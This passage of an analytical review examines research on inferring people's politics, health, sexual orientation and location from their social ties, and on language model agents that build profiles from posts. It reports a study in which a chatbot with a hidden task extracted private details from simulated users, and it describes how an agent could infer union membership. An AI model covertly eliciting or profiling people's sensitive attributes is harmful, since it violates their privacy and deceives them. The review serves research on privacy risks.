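This gives a 73% probability of following a politician at the user's own position, 50% at a distance of 1 and about 5% at a distance of 2. Lena follows the politicians at −1 and 0, but not the other three. The product of the probabilities of all five choices measures how well a position fits her.

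| Lena's position | Probability of exactly her five choices |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.174 |
| −0.5 | 0.277 |
| 0 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.003 |

The best fit is slightly left of centre, where her choices are almost 90 times as probable as they would be if she were at 1. This estimate depends on the politicians she doesn't follow as well as those she does. In practice, software can estimate the politicians' positions at the same time, because politicians with similar views tend to share followers.

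The example also suggests where this kind of evidence fails. A journalist may follow all five politicians for work, and the calculation would put the journalist in the centre whatever their opinions. Someone who follows no politicians gives the model little to use. A strong correlation with voting records means the estimates are in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show how often the method picks the correct side for someone near the middle.

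People who show little interest in politics are a problem for all of this research. Hinds and Joinson cite a 2016 estimate that fewer than 5% of Twitter users stated a political affiliation, and those who did were probably more partisan than average. Cohen and Ruths tested how much this matters by comparing three groups of American accounts. Their software identified affiliation with 91% accuracy for politicians, 84% for users who had declared one, and 68% for "modest" users, who often mentioned politics but never stated a side. Accuracy for the modest users fell much further when the software was trained on politicians.

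Cohen and Ruths used the text of tweets, so their figures don't directly measure how well connections reveal politics. Their warning still applies to any study that takes its labels from people who announce their politics. Kosinski and colleagues took their labels from profiles, so their figure of 0.85 may be too high for people who leave the politics field blank. Barberá's comparison with voting records partly avoids this problem.

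Finer distinctions are harder to make. In a later study that Hinds and Joinson describe, people rated their own politics on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Software that read their tweets chose the right point only 22–27% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Much of the apparent success in this field comes from telling two well-separated groups apart.

### Health

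The best-known evidence on health comes from phone records. After the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records became public in 2013, American officials defended it by saying it covered only metadata, meaning who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Researchers at Stanford University tested how much such metadata reveals. Volunteers installed an Android app, MetaPhone, to share their phone logs and Facebook information with the researchers.

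*MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014) reports interim results for 546 participants, most of whom had supplied only a few months of data. The participants had been in contact with 33,688 different numbers. The researchers identified 18% of these numbers using the public Yelp and Google Places directories, then labelled the organisations whose business suggested something sensitive about a caller. The table shows some of the results.

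| Type of organisation | Participants with at least one call |
|---|---|
| Any health service | 57% |
| Dentistry and oral health | 18% |
| Mental health and family services | 8% |
| Sexual and reproductive health | 6% |
| Cardiology | 2% |
| Oncology | 1% |
| Substance abuse | 1% |
| Religious organisations | 8% |
| Political officeholders and campaigns | 4% |

The 57% figure attracted the most attention, and PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think* misreports it as a share of calls. It includes calls to dentists and opticians, which reveal little that most people would want to hide. The more sensitive categories are much smaller. One per cent of 546 people is about five, so the results show that such calls appear in ordinary phone logs, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often.

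The researchers could check their inferences from individual calls only for religion. Fifteen participants had phoned a religious organisation and had also stated a religion or atheism on Facebook. Assuming that people belonged to the religion they called most gave the right answer for 11 of the 15. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. Mayer and Mutchler don't say how often guessing the most common religion would have been right. They had no similar check for the medical calls.

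Series of calls with related places revealed more. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists and briefly with a medical laboratory, received calls from a pharmacy, and phoned a reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another phoned a shop that specialised in one type of semi-automatic rifle and had a long call with the customer service line of a firm that makes them. The researchers used public information to corroborate the first participant's heart condition and the second's gun ownership.

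Mayer and Mutchler described three more patterns but considered them too sensitive to ask about. One suggested multiple sclerosis, and another involved calls to a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis accessories. In the third, a woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, phoned the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. The security company Sophos introduced this case with "Somebody's pregnant". Mayer and Mutchler had not concluded that she was pregnant, and the calls alone don't establish it, since people also contact Planned Parenthood about contraception and testing.

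The researchers' inferences were correct for both patterns they checked, but they had chosen those patterns because they were striking. Nobody counted how many equally striking patterns would have led to a wrong conclusion, so the study gives no error rate for this kind of inference. A series of calls is strong evidence against coincidence, since few people would phone a cardiologist, a laboratory and a heart-monitor line by chance. It is much weaker evidence of who the patient is, because a man who looks after his father's heart condition might phone all the same places.

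Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published the full study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, in 2016 (Stanford News, 2016). It had 823 participants. They called their data "small and unrepresentative" and said that future work could check its inferences against better data than they had taken from Facebook (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). But they also described their automated methods as rudimentary, and the interim study had left 82% of the phone numbers unidentified. An analyst with a fuller directory and more data could probably infer more.

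There is much less evidence that ties to friends or pages reveal health. The closest results from Kosinski and colleagues are for smoking, drinking and drug use, which the volunteers reported in surveys. Likes predicted these with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.73, well below the figures for politics or for men's sexual orientation. The samples were also much smaller, with 856 people for drug use. Murat Kantarcioglu, who worked on the Dallas study, suggested to ABC News in 2009 that insurers might one day use information about people's friends to predict health risks, but he called the idea far-fetched at the time.

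### A clinic, a cause or a friend

These studies measured success so differently that their headline numbers can't simply be ranked.

| Attribute | Ties | Source of true answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation (men) | Friends at MIT | Profiles | 83% of gay men and 78% of straight men correct |
| Sexual orientation | Liked pages | Profiles | AUC of 0.88 for men, 0.75 for women |
| Party | Liked pages | Profiles | AUC of 0.85 |
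| Left–right position | Accounts followed | Voting records | Strong correlation |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drug use | Liked pages | Surveys | AUC of 0.65–0.73 |
| Religion | Phone calls | Profiles | 11 of 15 correct |
| Heart condition, gun ownership | Series of phone calls | Public information | Both cases confirmed |

The evidence is strongest for politics, where several kinds of ties work and one method's results match records from outside the platform. Two quite different kinds of ties can each indicate men's sexual orientation, but both studies got their true answers mainly from men who were open about it. The results for women are weaker. For health, the most vivid examples have been tested least systematically.

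The studies also rely on two different kinds of reasoning. An analyst can interpret a call to a cancer clinic from what the clinic does, without data on the caller's friends or on a large set of other people. In October 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a University of Texas student who had joined a choir for gay students and then became a member of its Facebook group without her knowledge. According to an account from Harvard Kennedy School, Facebook announced this to her whole network, including people from whom her privacy settings hid other signs of her orientation. Her relatives and friends could understand what the choir's name suggested without using statistics.

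A direct tie shows that someone is connected to a place or cause, but not why. Someone who calls a clinic may be a patient, a patient's daughter, a supplier or a job applicant. Someone who supports the No H8 Campaign may be straight. More ties of the same kind strengthen the inference only if they would be less likely under the other explanations. Repeated calls to a clinic make a wrong number unlikely, but a daughter arranging her mother's care would also call repeatedly.

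A tie to a friend is indirect evidence of a private attribute. As in the example of Nora's church, the inference depends on the base rate and on other people having stated the attribute. It usually changes the probability modestly, which is useful for ranking thousands of people but a poor basis for a conclusion about one of them.

Most Likes work in the same way, even though they connect a person to a page. A Like for Britney Spears is evidence only because of who else liked her page. The 5% figure matters because it means most of the model's success came from ties that no human reader would have noticed. Direct ties are easy to interpret but rare on a public profile. Phone records contain more of them, because people have to contact a clinic to get an appointment but don't have to Like it publicly.

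Direct ties and statistical inference from friends also expose different people. Using a clinic or joining a support group creates a direct tie wherever someone records the contact, even if the person is private elsewhere. Statistical inference mainly exposes people whose friends are open about themselves. A newcomer to a city who joins an openly gay circle of friends may be easy to classify, while a man who has been out for decades may not be easy to classify if his friends leave their profiles blank.

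### Whether the results still hold

The Facebook and phone data behind these results are all more than ten years old, and some parts will have aged worse than others. A call to an oncology clinic means much the same today as it did in 2014, but the traits associated with liking *Desperate Housewives* in 2012 are probably a poor guide to people who were in primary school then. Repeating the work of Kosinski and colleagues would require new Likes and new true answers about people's attributes, and might produce a higher or lower AUC. Learned patterns can also be less reliable in a different place. Song and Palanisamy's model became much less accurate in another province of the same country.

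How well a man's friends predict his sexual orientation depends on how open people are about theirs. If more gay men now state their orientation, the MIT method would have more labelled friends to count and be more informative. But if straight men also have more openly gay friends than they did in 2007, the difference between the two groups may have narrowed. The MIT study can't show which effect is larger, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to people today.

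Access has changed too. Friendster, which supplied data for two of the seven studies of sexual orientation, no longer exists, and neither does Google+. Marcus explains that Jernigan and Mistree could read classmates' friend lists despite their privacy settings because both students belonged to Facebook's MIT network, access a stranger wouldn't have had even then. Kosinski and colleagues noted in 2013 that Likes were public by default, but a company can change a default at any time.

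Whoever already holds the data can still make these inferences. Kosinski's volunteers shared their Likes through an app, and the Stanford participants installed software that copied their phone logs, so the studies come closer to showing what a social network, an app developer or a phone company could infer from its own records. Neither study measured what an outsider could collect from public pages. The companies' records are also far larger than the studies' samples. Mayer and Mutchler had a few months of data on hundreds of people, and they pointed out that phone companies held several years of data on millions.

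Such data does not always stay with the company that collected it. Hinds and Joinson cite the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used data from about 87 million Facebook accounts without the users' explicit consent.

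## Does silence, or staying off a platform, protect a person?

Leaving a sensitive field blank or never opening an account keeps a person's own statements out of a company's records, but it doesn't remove what other people share. Suppose Omar has never joined a social network, but several of his friends have, and they let its app copy the address books on their phones. The company then has Omar's number and a partial list of his friends. If some of those friends have stated their religion, the company can guess his.

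In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Emre Sarigol, David Garcia and Frank Schweitzer call the result a shadow profile. A partial shadow profile contains what a user of the platform chose not to reveal, while a full one describes someone without an account, such as Omar.

Companies have the data needed to make these inferences. By 2014 Facebook's mobile app had more than a billion users, and its terms allowed it to read their contacts and see how often they called or e-mailed each one. A bug in 2013 revealed that Facebook was storing phone numbers and e-mail addresses taken from other users' contact lists. Garcia reports in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that the bug affected 6 million users. Company officials said this wasn't a privacy breach, because members had submitted the data voluntarily.

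A company can store someone's phone number without inferring their sexual orientation. According to Techlicious, Facebook said it kept no shadow profiles of people without accounts. Sarigol and colleagues offer no evidence that such profiles exist, and their study and later ones measure what a company could infer.

### Guessing about people who had not joined yet

A guess about someone outside a platform is hard to check, because the platform has no true answer to compare it with. Sarigol and colleagues avoided this problem by using Friendster, which numbered its users in the order they joined. They could take the first 60% of users to join, for example, treat the other 40% as outsiders, and check guesses about them against the profiles they later filled in.

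The data came from 3.4 million public profiles that the Internet Archive had saved. The researchers sorted users into six groups by their gender and the genders they wanted to date or have a relationship with. For each user, software counted the members of each group among the user's friends, friends of friends and, in the test of partial profiles, people one step further away. It learned from users whose group was known, then guessed the group of the rest.

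To test partial profiles, the researchers hid the orientation of some members and varied the share who disclosed it from 10% to 90%. To test full profiles, they varied the share of eventual users who had joined, and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists. The software had no data about an outsider except these ties, so it had to predict gender as well as orientation.

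They scored the guesses with Cohen's kappa, which discounts success that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If software is right 70% of the time where chance would give 50%, κ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The researchers then calculated a "privacy leak factor", the slope of κ as more people disclose or join. The outsider column below assumes that 90% of members share their contacts.

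| Group | Share of users | Leak factor for members, as others disclose | Leak factor for outsiders, as others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gay women | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Among members who did not disclose, gay men lost the most privacy as other users disclosed. Their factor of 0.24 means that their κ rises by about 0.19 when the share of users who disclose grows from 10% to 90%. Among outsiders, bisexual women's exposure grew fastest as the network expanded. The two columns measure responses to different changes, so they can't show whether members or outsiders are more exposed. A group with a low factor may already be highly exposed, because the factor measures only how fast exposure grows.

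The labels are also rough. About 15% of the men in these groups are labeled bisexual, compared with about 1% in the MIT study, so the label probably includes many men who wouldn't have described themselves that way.

When 60% of eventual users had joined the platform and 90% of those shared their contacts, the software correctly classified about 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend on it. This is a modest result, because labelling everyone a straight man would probably have been right almost as often. Accuracy was higher for outsiders who had more friends on the platform, and for those whose friends were themselves well connected. Gay men were easier to identify when more of their friends were gay men. The software found only 9% of gay outsiders when about a tenth of their friends were gay men, and did clearly better when the share was between a fifth and a half.

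For gay women who were members, the method's precision reached 60%, but its recall was only 2–4%. Gizmodo reported that the method predicted sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, but a single figure can't describe the results for six groups of such different sizes.

*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) studied Friendster again, this time including relationship status. It again found that members' data predicted outsiders' attributes, and that network size and members' tendency to share contacts multiplied each other's effect. Omar's case suggests why the effects multiply. If he has 20 friends, 25% of them have joined, and 40% of those members share their contacts, the company sees two of his friendships. Doubling either percentage raises that to four, and doubling both raises it to eight.

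### The same test on Twitter

Nobody knew which Friendster members had actually shared their contacts. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018), Garcia, Goel and colleagues repeated the test on a working platform. They sampled 1,017 users and counted anyone a user had mentioned at least four times as that user's friend. They kept only friends who had joined Twitter before the user and had posted from its phone app, which they treated as a sign of having shared contacts. They guessed that the user lived in the most common city among those friends.

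Guesses based only on a person's friends named the right city 32% of the time, and half were within 69 km. Garcia and colleagues say that methods with full information about a user typically miss by 28 to 57 km, so for location, knowing only a person's friends is not much worse than having the person's own data as well. Guesses based on random users were typically off by more than 6,000 km, but this comparison is less useful because those users could live anywhere in the world.

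The researchers also tried to predict the general content of people's short biographies. Across the whole sample, predictions based on friends were no better than those based on random users. Using friends improved the predictions only for people with an above-average number of contacts already on Twitter.

All the "outsiders" in these studies eventually joined, and people who never join may have different friends. The ties also come from what people did on the platform after joining, so some may not have existed before then. Both problems could make real outsiders harder to predict. But the Twitter method was a simple vote among friends, and a company with full address books could use a better method.

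### Hidden lists and hidden ties

Hiding a friend list is a smaller step than staying off a platform and has a similar weakness, because a friendship usually appears on both people's lists. Suppose Nora, from the church example, hides her list of ten friends but seven of them leave theirs public. Other users can still find her name on those seven lists. Only her friendships with the three people who also hide their lists are hidden from other users, and the platform still has a record of all ten.

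The incomplete list can even be more misleading than the full one. Nora's three openly religious friends may well be among the seven who share freely. Anyone who applied the earlier calculation to those seven would count three friends as evidence for membership and four as evidence against it, compared with seven against in the full list. The estimate would rise from 65% to 76%, although Nora had revealed less.

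Beigi and Liu describe a study that estimated Facebook users' ages by rebuilding part of their friend lists from other people's lists. Many friend lists were public at the time. *Analysis of publicly disclosed information in Facebook profiles* (2017) examined 479,000 profiles collected in 2012 and found that people left the friend list public more often than any other item.

Companies may also be able to infer friendships that no one has listed. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) tested whether a platform could tell if two non-members who knew the same member also knew each other. They took Facebook networks from five American universities, treated some students as non-members, and hid the ties among them. They then trained software on some universities and used it to predict the hidden ties at another from the pattern of ties alone.

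When at least half the students were members and at least 40% of members shared their address books, the AUC was above 0.85 at four of the five universities in nearly all the simulations. Precision was lower. The shorter paper, *You are who knows you*, reports that in many of those simulations at least 40% of the top-ranked pairs were friends. That is far better than chance, since usually fewer than 3% of the pairs were friends, but more than half of the inferred friendships could still be false. Those errors would make any guess about Omar's religion that relied on the inferred friendships less reliable.

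### What friends' posts contain

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied how much a person's contacts reveal about what that person will write. They collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most.

Their method comes from the mathematics of data compression. Starting from each word in a person's posts, it finds the shortest run of words that hasn't appeared before. If these runs are long, the person often repeats familiar phrases and the next word is easier to predict. For a text of N words, the average uncertainty in bits is

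h = N log₂ N / Σ Λᵢ

where Λᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i. A typical user had an h of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words from a vocabulary of about 5,000. To measure what contacts reveal, the researchers looked for the same runs in the contacts' earlier posts instead of the person's own. They then converted h into predictability, the highest share of next words that any method could get right.

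A person's own past posts gave an average predictability of about 53%, and the posts of eight or nine contacts gave as much. Extrapolating beyond 15 contacts, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 60.8% from contacts alone and 64.0% from contacts and the person's own posts together. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after someone deleted their account.

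Much of that 95% reflects ordinary English and the day's news. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, or with random posts from the same hours, predictability approached 51.2%, close to what a person's own posts achieved. Real contacts add 9.6 percentage points to the strangers' figure, and including the person's own posts as well adds another 3.2. Measured from the strangers' baseline, contacts supply 75% of the personal information.

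The 75% figure is a large share, but it refers to an upper limit on predicting words. Bagrow and colleagues didn't train a model to reach that limit, and they didn't predict anyone's politics or health. No one in the study left Twitter, either. If someone did, their friends would stop replying to them, and what those friends posted later would probably be less informative.

### Whose decision is it?

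These findings support the argument that privacy is partly collective. "You are not in full control of your privacy," Garcia told Science News. Rules based on consent rest on the assumption that each person decides about their own data, but Omar's friends decided about his when they tapped "allow". Economists call a harm that a deal causes to people outside it an externality. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) applies the idea to consent, since firms can learn about people who refuse by using data from people who agree.

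Critics can reply that partial control is still worth having, because people's exposure depends heavily on what they do themselves. Kosinski and colleagues' model needs a person's own Likes, so it cannot infer anything about someone who has never Liked anything. People who lock their profiles may undo some of the protection by commenting on public pages. Gundecha, Tang and colleagues treat such comments as a separate source of clues in *Exploring Personal Attributes from Unprotected Interactions*. An account that states a home city reveals it directly, while a vote among friends on Twitter gave the right city only a third of the time.

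Whether silence or staying off a platform protects a person depends on the attribute. Friends reveal location so well that staying off Twitter would have hidden little more than the exact town. Staying off did protect the biographies of people with few contacts on the platform. On Friendster, most gay women who did not disclose their orientation remained undetected, but silence protected gay men less as more of the other members disclosed theirs.

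Some of what looks like personal choice depends on other people. In Bagrow's data, people who posted eight times a day were about 17% more predictable from their closest contact's posts than people who posted once a day, although the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. But how much a contact's posts revealed about a person depended on how often the contact mentioned that person, and hardly at all on how often the person mentioned the contact. Similarly, someone who stays off a platform can reduce the number of friends they have on it only by having fewer friends or persuading them to leave.

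Refusing to upload an address book is easier, but it mainly protects the people listed in it. Omar benefits only if his friends refuse, and they have little reason to think of him when an app asks for access. Garcia argues for collective remedies, such as cooperatives that manage their members' data, because better privacy settings for each user would not address this problem.

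## What do language model agents add to the older methods?

The methods described so far start with a list of people, a list of the ties between them, and the attribute already known for some of them. To guess Omar's religion from his friends' address books, for example, a platform first has to turn the address books into a network. Language model agents can start with unorganised posts, web pages and pictures. This lets them use far more material, but it also adds steps at which an inference can go wrong.

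### Starting without a network

TIMME, a dataset for telling Democrats from Republicans on Twitter, shows how much preparation a network classifier needs. According to *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?* (2024), the dataset contains 21,015 users and about 6.5 million follows, retweets, replies, mentions and likes between them. It also includes the known affiliations of 586 politicians and 2,976 other users.

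Software can predict ideology from data this orderly without any text, as in the experiments of *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025), which deliberately leave text out. Song and Palanisamy point out that earlier attacks on social networks usually need data from several sources and a target network in which some people have already disclosed the attribute.

A language model doesn't need labelled examples of each attribute, because it has already learned a lot about people from its training text. It can infer that someone who complains about exams and a student loan is probably young, and the same model can also guess their religion or job. But a classifier fitted to labelled data learns how common an attribute is in that data, while a language model has only a rough estimate of the base rate.

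A model trained for a narrow question can still do better than a general language model. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) compared a smaller model they had trained on labelled Reddit posts with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model they used without extra training. The trained model got the writer's age group right for 66% of posts, and GPT-4o for 41%. GPT-4o did slightly better on gender, with 76% compared with 72%, although the researchers tested it on only 100 posts. They still chose GPT-4o for their study, partly because it could guess attributes they had no labelled data for.

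### From scattered traces to a conclusion

Suppose the warehouse owner uses an agent to infer whether Rosa belongs to the union. The agent first collects traces, such as Rosa's public posts and pages that mention her. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that does this in rounds, using what it has found to choose what to look for next. This lets it start with very little information, but an early mistake can send later searches in the wrong direction. The traces also cover some parts of Rosa's life better than others. If she writes constantly about her garden and never about work, the agent will have plenty of text but almost no evidence about whether she belongs to the union.

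Next, the agent has to decide which traces belong to the same person. In a network dataset, each account already has its own number, but on the web several women may share Rosa's name, and Rosa may use several names herself. The agent could attribute a stranger's details to Rosa if it confuses the two women, or lose evidence if it fails to connect two of Rosa's accounts.

A few posts by other people may barely affect a profile's accuracy. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a tenth of each invented user's comments with comments by other users. Their profiling system's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points for any attribute. Posts by a real person with the same name as the target would probably reduce accuracy more, because they would fit together into a coherent but wrong account.

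The agent then turns text into ties. It records "Lunch with Ines again" as a connection between Rosa and Ines, although the text doesn't identify which Ines, or show whether the two are friends or just share a break. Pictures can supply ties too. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) describes a system with one model for text, one for images and a third that combines their findings. Chen and colleagues' agent looks at people in photographs to confirm relationships. But two wedding guests photographed at the same table may have no connection beyond the seating plan.

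These ties could mean that Rosa is a member, or that she simply works the same shift as members. A fluent explanation can make membership seem more likely than it is, particularly if the agent ignores that only 10 of the 100 silent staff belong. Keeping several possibilities open helps, and Du and colleagues' system can record up to three values for an attribute.

The agent then checks its hypotheses by looking for evidence that would tell them apart, such as a post about paying union dues. This check can fail if the agent searches only for confirmation, or treats two pages as independent when one copied the other. Chen and colleagues' agent compares new evidence with its notes and can add, change or delete a fact, but it can remove a false fact only if it comes across evidence that contradicts it.

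Finally, when the agent writes its conclusion, it can turn "has friends in the union" into "union member". Finding the right pages doesn't prevent this kind of error. Chen and colleagues tested several models on consenting researchers, and for one model, over 99% of the pages were about the right person, but only 79% of the facts were correct.

Small error rates add up over six stages. If each stage went right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, about 74% of the conclusions would be correct. Good checking can raise that share by catching earlier mistakes.

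### Clues in ordinary posts

The first studies of this kind of inference had language models read text but not search for more. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. The clues could be as slight as a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, which suggests that the writer probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make them.

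The first guess from GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. Its first guess was right about 98% of the time for sex but only 62.5% of the time for income.

The researchers worked out the right answers themselves from the same comments and kept only those they were fairly sure of. That left 1,066 answers, or about two of the eight attributes per user. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers about attributes the comments revealed. It is weak evidence about users whose comments revealed nothing, and a user who lied would have misled both the researchers and GPT-4.

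Unlike the models, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and look up difficult clues online. They relied on the forum's name for 51 answers, but GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone. Labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

Many of the clues were details such as slang and local habits rather than names or places. After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed every location, name, date and number it could detect, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the examples with the most obvious clues but by only 8 on the hardest, because the tool left in slang and local habits.

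A language model can also produce new evidence by asking questions, which a network classifier cannot do. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot whose hidden task was to learn where its users lived, their age and their sex. In 224 conversations it got 59% of these details right, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. GPT-4 played both parts, so the result doesn't show how well real people would resist.

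### Dividing the work among agents

In Staab and colleagues' main method, a language model reads a fixed set of comments once. Du and colleagues built a system called AutoProfiler that instead works through a user's posts in batches of ten until none remain. They based its four agents on the way police profilers divide up an investigation. The Strategist decides what to do next, the Retriever collects each batch, and the Extractor proposes attributes. The Summarizer compares these with the existing profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions.

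Each entry in the profile has a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence for it. The Strategist and Summarizer work from these compact entries instead of the full history, which allowed the system to handle users with more than 1,500 comments. When the researchers turned off this memory management, accuracy on occupation fell from 95% to 67%.

They compared AutoProfiler with the single pass on SynthPAI, a public set of comments by 300 invented users. Both methods used GPT-4.

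| Attribute | Single pass (% correct) | AutoProfiler (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 73.9 | 95.4 |
| Age | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Relationship status | 79.2 | 89.6 |
| Income | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Location | 80.0 | 88.1 |
| Education | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Place of birth | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Sex | 92.8 | 93.7 |

AutoProfiler did better on every attribute, by a wide margin for occupation but only slightly for sex. On 220 real Twitter accounts with names and places masked, 86–90% of its inferences were correct. The researchers checked inferences about academics and doctoral students against public homepages. A second copy of GPT-4 graded the inferences about celebrities, so it could have made the same errors as the first and marked them correct.

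AutoProfiler also inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users, including health conditions and family troubles. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 1,000 inferences and accepted every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5. Inferences with those scores made up 98% of the total. The researchers had no independent facts about these users, so their check shows only that the posts supported the inferences. An inference could still be false if a user had been joking.

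On Twitter, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per user. The researchers needed about an hour to profile a user by hand, which they priced at $30, so they describe the system as 120 times faster and about 50 times cheaper. Those figures are based on GPT-4's June 2024 prices and on users who had written only about 2,600 words on average. The Reddit users had written roughly 14 times as much, so profiling them would have cost more.

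Dividing the work among four agents accounts for much of the expense. An Extractor working alone cost $0.23 and took 7 seconds per user. GPT-4 could name 72% of the celebrities from the Extractor's profiles, compared with 92% from the profiles produced by all four agents, although the model already knew a lot about these people.

A later comparison casts doubt on how much the extra agents add. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested the single pass and AutoProfiler on SynthPAI with GPT-4o. The single pass got 88.7% of the attributes right and AutoProfiler 88.3%, so AutoProfiler's advantage had disappeared. The newer model may have benefited less from the extra agents. The marking was also lenient, accepting, for example, any age range that contained the true age. But Du and colleagues still found a clear advantage for AutoProfiler with GPT-5, an even newer model, so a better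 model probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Tracing a guess to its sources

Khan and colleagues built their own system, GraphProfiler, to show which posts an inference depends on. It turns each post into entries in a graph, such as "limited income" or "budgeting for essentials", links related entries, and records which post each one came from. To infer an attribute, the model retrieves the relevant part of the graph and cites the entries that support its answer. Software then traces those entries back to the original posts.

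GraphProfiler's graph links concepts within one person's posts and includes no friend or follow lists. Its results therefore show what a model can do with organised text, but they are not evidence about homophily or friends of friends.

The researchers tested it on SynthPAI and on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. The PANDORA test used 208 users with 93,591 comments and covered only age and sex, which the users had stated in labels beside their names. The table shows the percentage of attributes each method inferred correctly. The last column covers the 143 users for whom all three methods produced an answer.

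| Method | SynthPAI | PANDORA | PANDORA, shared users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 88.7 | 92.1 | 94.8 |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3 | 57.0 | 82.2 |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7 | 84.6 | 85.3 |

The single pass was the most accurate in every comparison. It failed on seven PANDORA users, whose histories were too long for the model to read at once. AutoProfiler failed on 64 users, mostly those with long histories, and GraphProfiler failed on none. The graph therefore made inference more reliable for people who had written a lot, but not more accurate for the rest.

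The main benefit of a language model agent is that people can inspect the evidence for its inferences. On the PANDORA dataset, a typical inference cited only about 3% of the user's posts. Two annotators, who didn't know which posts the system had cited, judged that cited posts supported the inference 85% of the time, compared with 33% for posts chosen at random.

A model might still cite relevant posts that had little effect on its answer. To test this, Khan and colleagues took from each dataset 30 users whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and repeated the inference. On PANDORA, 73.3% of the inferences were still correct, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. On SynthPAI, the figures were 66.4% and 80.9%.

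Removing a few random posts from a long history should change very little, so some of the loss after random deletion may come from the graph varying each time the system rebuilds it. The gap of about 15 percentage points between deleting cited posts and deleting random ones is a better measure of how much the cited posts mattered. In one case, deleting the cited posts about part-time work and tight budgets changed an invented user's estimated income from low to medium, while random deletion left it at low.

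Most inferences persisted even after the targeted deletion, probably because other posts contained similar clues. The researchers also didn't compare GraphProfiler with a simpler system that retrieves and cites posts without a graph, so the graph may not be necessary.

### How much do the ties add?

Very few experiments measure how much people's connections contribute to a language model's guesses. The single-pass method, AutoProfiler and GraphProfiler all worked from what people wrote, without a list of their friends.

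Yu and colleagues included people's connections in the data they gave a language model, but they didn't test the connections separately. They built The Neighborhood, a simulated social network with invented users, and recruited 262 people who believed they were trying out a new platform. The participants used it for at least five minutes. GPT-4o then used profiles, posts, comments, likes and follows to guess the age, gender, region and personality of the 218 participants who agreed to this and had no technical problems.

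Participants who had taken more actions on the platform rated the guesses as slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.093 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even this weak result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers combined the ratings for all four attributes and so counted each person several times. The trend also did not hold above 25 actions, often because people had liked many posts in quick succession.

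Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that likes and follows add to what a model can infer from text. They report "a marked improvement" over their earlier test on single Reddit posts, but accuracy rose only from 76% to 78% for gender and from 41% to 43% for age. The two tests also used different people and amounts of text. Nobody tested follows separately from posts and likes. Because the other users were invented, following one of them could reveal an interest but not a real friendship.

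A more direct test of follow lists was much smaller. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues created 48 X accounts for invented people. They planned for half the accounts to follow 25 others, including news outlets and commentators that matched the invented person's politics. X suspended 21 of the 48, leaving 27 for the analysis.

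Two OpenAI models that could browse the web were generally more accurate about accounts that followed others than about accounts that didn't, while a small Llama model was mostly less accurate. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had matched the follows to politics, but accuracy improved most clearly for gender and age, so chance is a plausible explanation. The researchers confirmed that the models could read posts, replies, biographies and profile pictures, but don't mention the models retrieving follow lists.

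The models may have relied heavily on names and pictures. They were about as accurate on gender and politics for the suspended accounts, where little else was visible, as for the others. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the OpenAI models on 1,384 real accounts, with better results, but didn't measure how much knowing whom each account followed contributed.

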